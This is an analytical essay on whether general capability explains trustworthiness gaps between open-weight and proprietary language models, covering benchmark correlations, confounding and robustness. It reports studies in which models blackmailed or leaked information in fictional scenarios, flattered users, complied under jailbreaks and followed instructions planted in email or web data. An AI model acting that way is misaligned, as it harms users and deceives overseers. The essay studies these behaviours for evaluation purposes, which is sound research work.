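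Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which task scores follow an S-shaped curve and parameter count helps predict ability, and found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

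Kearns concludes that the single general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, which seems too strong. The S-shaped version without parameter count produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to be mostly responsible for the split. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size clearly matters, but the tasks still have a lot in common without it.

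*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) ran a similar analysis on a July 2026 leaderboard of frontier models. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance in the main analysis. This rose to 90.2% when Zhu used one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, and to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores. All three figures suggest a dominant factor, but the shared variance it leaves out ranges from 5.5% to 25.5%.

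A second test in the same paper raises a more serious problem for adjusting for capability. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, while the first of three factors explained 11%. The three factors overlapped heavily, which is presumably why the first did so badly alone. An analyst who used that factor to measure capability in a regression would be controlling for much less than general capability.

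Even a plain average depends on its weights. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 38% of them the model that leads under equal weights did not come first. That model ranked 441st on MATH. An adjusted gap is more believable if it stays about the same under two or three capability scores.

### Is capability a cause of openness or a result of it?

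If companies keep their strongest models closed because those are worth the most, capability affects both whether a model is open and how trustworthy it is, which makes it a confounder. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses a common cause like this as its first example of a good control, because adjusting for it removes an association between openness and trustworthiness that openness didn't cause. Companies do sometimes keep their stronger models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart in August 2025, and gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, scored 9 points lower on Epoch AI's index.

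Openness could also lower capability, because a company that gives its weights away may earn less from them, invest less and end up with weaker models. In that case capability is a mediator, a step on the path from openness to trustworthiness. Adjusting for it removes part of the real effect of openness, a problem Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias.

Suppose 10 of the 27.5 points of capability difference in the invented example arise this way. Keeping the weights closed then raises trust by 4 points directly and by 5 through capability, for a total of 9, but the adjusted gap is still 4.

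That 4 correctly measures only the effect of closing the weights when capability stays the same. It is about the right figure for a policymaker deciding whether to block the release of one finished model, since that model's capability is already set. The total effect would be more relevant to a permanent ban on open release, which could change what companies invest in for years.

The direct effect can also come out wrong if something unmeasured affects both capability and trust. Funding is an obvious candidate. Take a second invented case, in which being proprietary has no direct effect on trust:

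$$\text{capability} = 40 + 20 \text{ if proprietary} + 20 \text{ if well funded}$$

$$\text{trust} = 30 + 0.5 \times \text{capability} + 10 \text{ if well funded}$$

Suppose a poorly funded proprietary model and a well-funded open-weight model both score 60 on capability, but the proprietary model scores 60 on trust and the open-weight model scores 70. Matching on capability would make proprietary models look 10 points less trustworthy, even though closing the weights increases capability, which raises trust by 10 points. The comparison misleads because the open-weight model could reach a capability of 60 only with good funding, which also paid for its safety work.

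Epidemiologists have found the same pattern with birth weight. Babies born to smokers had higher mortality than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those born to smokers had lower mortality. Smoking probably didn't protect them. As Cinelli and colleagues explain, when a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, there must be another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may also raise the baby's risk of dying.

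Capability could plausibly be both a confounder and a mediator, and funding may contribute to both roles. Benchmark scores alone can't separate these roles. Comparing open-weight and proprietary models from the same company would at least hold some of the funding constant.

### Models with no counterpart

No open-weight model in the first invented example has a capability above 60, so the proprietary models at 70 and 80 have no open-weight counterparts. Regression still estimates a gap for them by extending the open-weight line. Suppose that trust among open-weight models stops rising at capability 60. An open-weight model with a capability of 80 would then have a trust score of 60, which is 14 points below the proprietary model's. The data for the eight models would be the same, so the regression would still estimate a gap of 4 points.

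In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best open-weight model with a score was Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. Any estimate of how trustworthy an open-weight model as strong as GPT-5.5 would be was therefore an extrapolation. The range of capability that only proprietary models reach also keeps moving. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, so a comparison that was impossible in December may be possible by spring, but by then there will probably be newer proprietary models without an open-weight match.

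Two models can also match on general capability and still differ in the skill a particular test needs. Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind proprietary models in cybersecurity than in general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photos. A study of trustworthiness with images should probably match models on vision as well, or it may count mistakes in reading the images as failures of trustworthiness.

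### Older proprietary models, newer open-weight ones

Another problem is that open-weight models take time to catch up, so a matched pair often consists of an older proprietary model and a newer open-weight one, such as GPT-5 from August 2025 and GLM-5.1 from April 2026. Safety training may have improved in those eight months, and the newer model may have been trained on more of the public trustworthiness tests.

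Suppose trust scores rise by half a point for each month later a model is released, whatever its capability. If the open-weight model in the invented pair at 60 is eight months newer, it gains 4 points and the gap disappears. A study would then report that openness makes no difference, although openness still lowers the score by 4 points.

Adding release date to the regression helps only if date and capability aren't too closely correlated. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variance in the first, general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this 15-point drop runs from −5 to 33, so it's hard to say how much of the factor reflects only the passage of time. Zhu also warns that the adjustment removes real progress, because newer models come with better data and training methods.

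Comparing models from the same release window is cleaner, and Zhu recommends it for buyers choosing between current models. Some pairs are close in both date and capability. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B and the proprietary GPT-5 mini came out two weeks apart and scored 0.2 points apart on Epoch's index. But neither was the strongest model of its time, so such pairs don't solve the problem for the strongest models.

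### Why not compare models of the same size?

Parameter count is mostly unavailable for proprietary models, although it looks like a simpler control than a capability score. Zhu used release date partly because of this missing data. An analyst who left out every model of unknown size would lose nearly the whole proprietary group.

A mixture-of-experts model's size is ambiguous even when the developer publishes it, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters in total but uses 22 billion at a time, so it could reasonably be grouped with 20B models or with 200B ones. The smaller number is a better guide to how much computation the model needs, and the larger one to how much memory, but neither measures what the model can do.

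Models with the same number of parameters are also more capable than they used to be. Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index. Gemma 2 9B came out less than a year later with about an eighth of the parameters and scores almost 120. More training data is probably part of the reason, since Epoch AI estimates that the amount of data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold each year since 2022. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

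Two models of the same size and year can also score very differently. Qwen-7B scored nearly 17 points higher than Baichuan-7B, though they came out about four months apart in 2023. In Kearns's data, parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variance on individual tasks, so about half the variance is unexplained even on the task that size predicts best.

Size works better as a proxy for capability within a single model family, where the developer has used similar data and methods for every version. Comparing the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 is a fair test of what extra parameters do. Comparing a 70B model from 2023 with one from 2026 would mostly measure three years of progress in training.

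## Which trustworthiness scores rise with general capability?

Adjusting for capability changes a gap only if the trustworthiness score moves with capability. If the score falls as capability rises, the proprietary models look better after adjustment. Suppose the two groups have equal average scores on a test where the score falls by 0.2 points for each point of capability, and the proprietary models are 27.5 capability points ahead. At equal capability, the proprietary models would score 5.5 points higher than the open-weight models.

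Ren and colleagues ran the first systematic test of which trustworthiness scores rise with general capability. They correlated their capability score with dozens of safety scores across 26 chat models, from the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 to Falcon 180B. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. All 26 have open weights. Ren and colleagues left proprietary models out of the main analysis, mainly because some of the tests require the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and these are hard to get for proprietary models.

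Here is a selection of their results. For comparison, capability benchmarks average 0.68 with one another, and anything under 0.40 counts as low.

| Test | What a high score means | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model judges everyday moral situations as people do | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It picks the true answer over a popular misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Another model rates its conversation highly | 0.79 |
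| BBQ, disambiguated | It answers correctly when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers to those of other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It doesn't favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | It doesn't guess from stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
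| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other on average. A more capable group of models should therefore score higher on all three, regardless of who made the models or how they were released.

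Richer developers' spending on safety training is unlikely to be the main reason for these correlations, because they also appear in base models, which have had no such training. Among 27 base models, ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores each had a correlation of 0.70 with capability. The chat models' scores also correlated with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, about as strongly as with capability (0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA).

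The two BBQ results show how much a test's design matters. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. A passage might describe a pensioner and a student who both sign up for a computer course, followed by a question about who found it difficult. The ambiguous version doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version says that the student struggled, so the question mostly tests reading. BBQ includes that version only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported it as a safety result.

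The low correlations are less stable than the high ones. CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of −0.32 among base models and 0.29 among chat models, while ambiguous BBQ went from 0.31 to −0.37. Chat training may have changed the relationship, or there may be little or no relationship. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.13 to 0.61 for the CrowS-Pairs correlation of 0.29, and 0.63 to 0.92 for ETHICS. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and aren't independent.

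More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test. The correlation was almost the same among base models (−0.66), so chat training can't be the whole cause. If this still holds for current models, a raw comparison with open-weight models understates how well proprietary models resist flattering the user, given their capability.

WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker, and a model's safety score falls as it answers more questions correctly. WMDP is in effect a capability test with the sign reversed, so the strong negative correlation between its safety score and general capability is unsurprising.

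A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. MACHIAVELLI scores fell as capability rose, but they differed little between models, so capability could produce only a small gap on that test.

### Knowledge and propensity

Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and propensity that fits many of these results. ETHICS measures knowledge, because a model does well if it can identify what people consider wrong. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, or what a model tends to do. A model can correctly label flattery as dishonest and still flatter. Knowledge scores should therefore rise with capability, while propensity scores could rise or fall.

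They also warn that intuitive distinctions like this one "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing. Their appendix contains several exceptions. Among chat models, the part of ETHICS about duties and obligations has a correlation of only 0.39 with capability, and ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, has a correlation of 0.31. Both tests measure knowledge, but their correlations are below the cut-off and so count as low.

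TruthfulQA is hard to classify because its correlation with capability depends on the test format and the scoring. The multiple-choice version resembles an ordinary exam. When models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o graded them, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell to 0.33. A model can score well on that measure by declining to comment. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. More capable models therefore seem to be better at giving answers that are both true and informative, but only slightly better at avoiding false statements.

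The distinction still helps in guessing whether a test's scores will rise with capability when nobody has measured the correlation yet. More recent evidence also suggests that a model's behaviour can differ from what it knows. *StereoTales* (2026), from the AI-testing company Giskard, had 23 frontier models write stories and then rate stereotypes for harmfulness. Every model produced harmful stereotypes, including some that it rated as harmful itself, and a test that only measured recognition would have missed them.

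### Which TrustLLM scores could capability explain?

The same distinction helps explain the gap in the *TrustLLM* results. Some of the benchmark's tasks use the same datasets as Ren and colleagues, and others are close to tasks in their study. The sorting below is approximate.

| TrustLLM task | Mostly measures | Nearest capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging everyday morality (ETHICS) | Knowledge | 0.82 |
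| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Knowledge | 0.81 |
| Recognising stereotypes | Knowledge | 0.76 to 0.77 (Winogender, disambiguated BBQ) |
| Choosing the moral option (MoralChoice) | Both | 0.47, with most models near 100% |
| Disagreeing with stereotypes | Propensity | 0.29 (CrowS-Pairs) |
| Refusing misuse and jailbreaks | Propensity | Weakly negative |
| Resisting sycophancy | Propensity | −0.67 |
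| Not leaking email addresses | Propensity | No equivalent |

Capability alone could produce a proprietary lead on the first three tasks. The review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that models that do well at stereotype categorisation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) also tend to be more trustworthy overall. Both tasks test comprehension, so this pattern would appear if better comprehension raised many of the trustworthiness scores.

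On the propensity tasks, a proprietary lead needs another explanation, such as safety training. The fairness dimension includes both the stereotype-recognition test and a propensity task that measures how often models agree with stereotyped sentences. According to the TrustLLM project's website, the agreement rate ranged from 0.5% to nearly 60%. Averaging the two tasks into one fairness score mixes a task that capability probably affects a lot with one that it may barely affect. The agreement rate also isn't a pure measure of propensity, because a weak model may say "agree" to everything.

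The older *DecodingTrust* results fit this sorting fairly well. Wang and colleagues compared models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, and GPT-4 came first on three: robustness to adversarial inputs, unfamiliar inputs and misleading examples. All three depend heavily on answering correctly when the input is odd. Llama 2, which is much less capable, came first on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness, which Wang and colleagues credit to the work its developers put into those areas.

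### Agent safety and the choice of metric

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2023 and early 2024, and most of the tests involve a chat or a quiz. People now also use models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by a different team (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, roughly half of them open-weight. It measured capability as a model's average score on two exams, MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), given to every model in the same way.

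One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, contains 571 records of agents at work. The model labels each record safe or unsafe. There are several ways to score the labels:

- Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.
- Specificity is the share of safe records that it labels safe.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while specificity correlated at only 0.16. Both metrics are calculated from the same answers, so R-Judge's correlation with capability depends on which metric is used.

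Suppose one model catches 95% of the unsafe records but clears only 35% of the safe ones, while another catches 60% and clears 70%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 65%, but the second has twice the specificity because it is less inclined to label records unsafe. Balanced accuracy mostly reflects how well a model can tell safe from unsafe, which is an ability. Specificity also depends on how readily the model says "unsafe", which is closer to a propensity. A knowledge test can therefore include a score that partly measures propensity.

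R-Judge's official score has a further problem. It is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *p* of records that really are unsafe, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. F1 also had the highest correlation with MMLU, at 0.76. A developer who chose a model by F1 would favor both general capability and a tendency to label safe cases as unsafe.

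AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. A failed attempt counts as safe, so a model can score better by being less capable. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm score, though it may have refused more often. On a test like this, low capability could make a small open-weight model look more trustworthy than it is.

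### Does behaviour get worse as models get stronger?

Wang and colleagues also put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions for each model. More capable models blackmailed or leaked more often. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding these actions was −0.44. Taken alone, this result looks similar to the one for sycophancy.

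However, the 95% interval ran from −0.85 to 0.09, so the data were also compatible with no relationship. Wang and colleagues then added 19 newer models, among which the correlation was 0.07. Across all 40 models it was −0.16, and the interval again included zero. The relationship may have weakened in newer models, or the first estimate may have been partly due to chance. The interval for the change also includes zero, so I'd treat the direction as unknown.

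The same audit tested whether safety scores help predict ordinary usefulness once capability is known. It measured usefulness by success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The capability average correlated with success at 0.60. The partial correlations between safety scores and success, controlling for capability, ranged from −0.23 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant.

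The safety scores may still add something, because with about 18 models a moderate relationship would probably have gone unnoticed. A true correlation has to be around 0.62 before a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting it.

One association survived the adjustment. Models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also resisted a separate set of jailbreak prompts better, with a partial correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure willingness to help with harm. Still, the result suggests that this willingness is a fairly consistent trait that knowledge exam scores don't capture.

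### How seven models produced a trade-off

Two correlations with specificity on R-Judge shrank as Wang and colleagues added models to their audit. The correlation with safety on AgentHarm went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Based on the early figure, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour had seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks. The correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

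Chance produces large correlations in small panels. If two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across *n* models has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which gives these approximate ranges:

| Models in the panel | Range that contains 95% of chance correlations |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.80 to 0.80 |
| 10 | −0.65 to 0.65 |
| 18 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 26 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
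| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| 121 | −0.18 to 0.18 |

The correlation of −0.64 was well within the range for seven models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The problem gets worse when a study compares many pairs of scores, as most trustworthiness studies do, because researchers naturally write about the pairs that stand out. If each pair independently has a one-in-four chance of reaching a correlation of 0.5 by luck, a study with ten pairs has a 94% chance of finding at least one.

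Several of the panels discussed earlier are about this small. *FinTrust* compared eight general-purpose models and *EvalSafetyGap* ten. With ten models, the correlation between a trustworthiness score and capability must be stronger than about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a weaker one doesn't show whether the score follows capability. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are enough to establish the strong results, such as those for ETHICS and sycophancy, but not to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

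Splitting a larger panel into groups again leaves too few models in each to give a reliable correlation. Within single developers in the expanded audit, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was 0.71 for Anthropic's five models, 0.59 for OpenAI's eight and −1.00 for Mistral's four. Even the Mistral result could be chance, since two unrelated scores would rank four models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve.

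### Models that take images

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Overall trustworthiness correlated with general capability at 0.60. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark into MultiTrust-X and tested 30 models, seven of them proprietary. The correlation rose to 0.69, which means capability accounts for about half of the variance in the overall score (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

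The overall score averages ten narrower ones, most of which correlate only weakly with each other. The main exceptions are truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private information, which tend to rise together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that all three depend on seeing the image accurately. If so, they partly measure knowledge and may account for much of the 0.69 correlation. The half of the variance that this correlation leaves unexplained includes any effect of safety training.

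A model can recognise risks well and still refuse few jailbreak prompts. Two open-weight models in the study, MiniGPT-4-Llama2 and mPLUG-Owl2, both build on Llama 2, but only mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained the language model further on images. mPLUG-Owl2 correctly identified the risk in a picture 81% of the time, against 43% for MiniGPT-4-Llama2. But when the researchers put jailbreak prompts inside images, mPLUG-Owl2 refused only 14.5% of them, while MiniGPT-4-Llama2 refused 79.5%. The extra training seems to have improved the model's perception but made it less likely to refuse.

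The published scores also show a raw gap of about 16 points, with proprietary models averaging 69.9 and open-weight models 53.6. Four GPT-4 and Claude models top the ranking. The other three proprietary models (Qwen-VL-Plus, Hunyuan-V and Gemini 1.0 Pro) average 61.6, slightly below the five best open-weight models at 63.7.

An experiment in the 2025 paper is more informative than the correlation because it changes one model instead of comparing different ones. Zhang and colleagues trained the open-weight LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety examples that included written reasoning about the risks, and replaced the part that processes images with one trained to withstand attacks. Its overall score rose 21 points, from 48.5 to 69.7, which is more than the raw gap. The model's size and base stayed the same, so an increase in general capability is unlikely to be the cause.

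The gain may overstate how much more trustworthy the model became. On 11 of the 32 tasks, refusing to answer raises a model's score, and training on safety examples teaches models to refuse. The same team also designed the benchmark and the training method. Even so, a small model clearly gained a great deal of measured trustworthiness despite the correlation of 0.69 across models.

### What a correlation can't show about openness

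A high correlation between trustworthiness and capability doesn't rule out an effect of openness. In the invented example used earlier to explain adjustment, the two correlated at 0.99, but proprietary models still scored 4 points higher on trustworthiness than open-weight models of equal capability.

In a panel with both open-weight and proprietary models, the correlation between capability and trustworthiness can come from a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with capability. Suppose three open-weight models have capability scores of 20, 30 and 40 and a trust score of 50 each, while three proprietary models have capability scores of 60, 70 and 80 and a trust score of 70 each. The rank correlation across all six models is 0.88, although trust does not rise with capability within either group. The correlations from MultiTrust and MultiTrust-X could have arisen this way,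 since the GPT-4 and Claude models were among the strongest and may also have had the most safety training.

If a bias score is unrelated to capability, capability can't explain a gap in that score between open-weight and proprietary models. This doesn't show that openness causes the gap, because the training data, the developer's priorities or a content filter could explain it instead.

The *Safetywashing* correlations include only open-weight models, so they avoid the problem of mixed groups but don't show how a proprietary model of equal capability would score. They estimate the slope among open-weight models, which is one input to an adjusted gap. Applying that slope to proprietary models assumes that it is the same for both groups. For the strongest proprietary models, it would also mean extrapolating, because GPT-4o scored clearly above all 26 open-weight models when Ren and colleagues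 recalculated the capability scores with it included.

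## Does robustness move with capability?

Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least three properties of a language model:

- It still answers correctly when the input contains typos, odd wording or unusual examples.
- It still refuses harmful requests when someone uses a jailbreak.
- It ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, document or web page.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that easily reads badly misspelt questions may also understand a cleverly disguised harmful request and comply with it. Capability seems to help a lot with typos and odd wording, but its effect on the other two properties is weak or inconsistent.

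### Typos, odd wording and unusual inputs

Accuracy on altered inputs rises with capability about as much as ordinary accuracy does. Ren and colleagues measured this correlation on the same chat models they used for their other safety measures. They used ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, with questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. They also used AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ANLI and 0.66 for AdvGLUE.

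AdvGLUE scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with 0.62 for the same GLUE tasks without any alterations. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 26 models. If coping with typos were a separate skill, some capable models would do badly on AdvGLUE and some weaker ones would do well, which would push its correlation below 0.62. The typos therefore add little information beyond what the plain questions provide.

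Scores on tests with harsher alterations may depend less on capability. The correlation with capability was 0.46 for AdvGLUE++, whose alterations target chat models such as Vicuna, compared with 0.66 for AdvGLUE, though chance could also explain the difference. Even for AdvGLUE, capability explains less than half of the variance in the rankings (0.66² ≈ 0.44), and some of the rest may be real robustness.

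A measure from image recognition can help to find it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on unusual inputs minus the accuracy that its ordinary score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unusual one, and β is a trend line fitted to models with no special robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

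The accuracies in this example come from Taori and colleagues. The predictions are invented, based on the assumption that ordinary models lose 10 points on the unusual test.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on unusual inputs | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

Model B gets more of the unusual inputs right, but only because it is better at the task in general. Someone choosing a model should still pick B.

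Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on photos that differed naturally from the usual test set. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and even that didn't always work.

A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse at the ordinary test. Some classifiers trained to resist tampering averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test made from video frames. But those built on the common ResNet-50 design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than ResNet-50 without that training. A weak open-weight model could score well on this measure for the same reason.

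Tests designed to defeat an older model can exaggerate differences in capability. ImageNet-A contains only photos that ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among stronger ones. If a language test follows the same pattern, and the open-weight models in a panel are weaker than the model it was designed to defeat while the proprietary ones are stronger, a modest capability difference will look like a large difference in robustness.

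A proprietary lead on altered inputs is therefore weak evidence of a difference beyond capability. To test for such a difference, an analyst could fit the trend line to open-weight models alone and measure how far the proprietary models lie above it. A line fitted to all the models would hide part of any effect of openness, as in the earlier invented example.

### Refusing harmful requests under pressure

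More capable models, by contrast, tended to be slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues tested three sets of jailbreaks, one written by people and two generated by software. Robustness scores, which are higher when more attacks fail, had correlations of −0.31, −0.43 and −0.28 with capability.

Only −0.43 is outside the range that chance usually produces with 26 models. The results make a strong positive relationship unlikely for those models, but they don't establish a negative one.

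In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 kinds of attack on 33 models. Within six model families, they found no correlation between size and robustness from 7B to 70B parameters. They found large differences between families and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

The scoring mostly keeps ability out of the result. An attack counts as successful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if it does the task badly. The exception is copyright, where an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. The largest models did worse on that test, probably because the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

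Newer studies disagree about whether larger models resist jailbreaks better. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve models the same 400 jailbreak prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time at 0.5B, 51% at 7B and 13% at 72B. Among Llama models, the success rate fell from 66% at 1B to 17% at 70B. Size may not be the only cause, because Pal ran the small models in compressed form and used hosted services for the large ones.

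*JailBound* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families, attacks succeeded more often on a mid-sized model (14B, 9B and 12B respectively) than on the smaller or larger versions.

Developers may train the large and small versions of a model differently, so comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of size. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, made while developing the open-weight model Beam, in which the company gave a 100B model and a 501B model the same safety training. The larger model refused harmless requests 48.7% less often than the smaller one, but it also refused harmful requests, or steered them towards something safe, 3.1% less often.

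A model with five times as many parameters was much better at recognising harmless requests but refused slightly fewer harmful ones. The comparison used one pair of early models and a preliminary version of Reflection AI's own benchmark, so the small drop in refusals may not be meaningful.

Mazeika and colleagues did roughly the reverse, changing the safety training without making the model bigger. They trained a 7B Mistral model to refuse while an automated attack kept adapting to it. That attack then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, which was unusually robust. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, slightly below the 6.5 of a standard Mistral 7B, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. The gain was smaller against attacks that differed from the one used in training.

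### Why stronger models can look robust to a fixed test

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that when one language model attacks another, success depends largely on the difference in capability between them and drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

They describe this as consistent with the negative correlations that Ren and colleagues reported. But Ren and colleagues had reversed the attack scores so that higher numbers meant safer models. Their negative correlations therefore mean that stronger targets were slightly easier to attack, whereas the other study found them harder to attack.

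Early Llama models might explain some of the disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and all three sizes of Llama 2 were much more robust than their capability predicted, probably because of their safety training. They left these four models out when fitting the overall trend. Ren and colleagues did include early Llama models, and Llama 2 7B had a below-average capability score of −1.86. A few weak but very robust models could make a correlation negative in a panel of 26.

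If the capability difference between attacker and target does matter for current models, a test with a fixed attacker will overstate the robustness of strong ones. Suppose an attacker with a capability of 60 succeeds 60% of the time against an open-weight model at 50, and 20% of the time against a proprietary model at 70. The proprietary model looks 40 points more robust. But if only the difference in capability matters, an attacker at 80 would also succeed against the proprietary model 60% of the time. The 40 points reflect each model's capability relative to one attacker, and attacks on the proprietary model will succeed more often as attackers improve.

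Comparing models of equal capability would remove this effect, because both would be equally far ahead of the attacker or behind it.

### How large is the raw gap on jailbreaks?

Pal's panel shows how much the raw gap can depend on the choice of models and on the difficulty of the test. It has ten open-weight models and two proprietary ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pal first sent plain harmful requests, then put the same requests inside published jailbreaks. These are the average rates at which the models complied:

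| Models | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| All ten open-weight models | 8.2% | 41.5% |
| The three open-weight models with at least 70B parameters | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| The two Gemini models | 1.9% | 11.4% |

The raw gap between open-weight and proprietary models is 6 points on plain requests and 30 points with jailbreaks. Both tests cover the same models, which rank in almost the same order on each (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the size of the gap partly reflects how difficult the test is. Among the large open-weight models, the gap with jailbreaks is under 3 points, which could be sampling error.

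Size doesn't fully explain robustness. Jailbreaks succeeded 41% of the time on Mixtral, which has 47B parameters, but 25% of the time on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8B. Adding Mixtral to the three large open-weight models would raise the group's average jailbreak success rate from 14% to 21%.

Adjusting for capability would probably shrink the proprietary lead in a panel like Pal's but slightly widen it in one like Ren and colleagues'. An analyst should estimate the relationship from the models being compared rather than take it from an older study.

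### Instructions planted in data

An AI agent that summarises someone's email has to read messages from strangers. If one of them contains an instruction, such as to forward a private file, the agent should summarise the instruction rather than follow it. Security researchers call this attack an indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user usually attempts, it often has the user as its victim.

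Capability could increase or reduce robustness. A stronger model may be better at working out whose instructions it should follow, but it may also be better at following any instructions it reads.

The largest test so far, by number of attempts, was a public competition in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in its data. Planted instructions worked 27% of the time, compared with 6% for direct messages.

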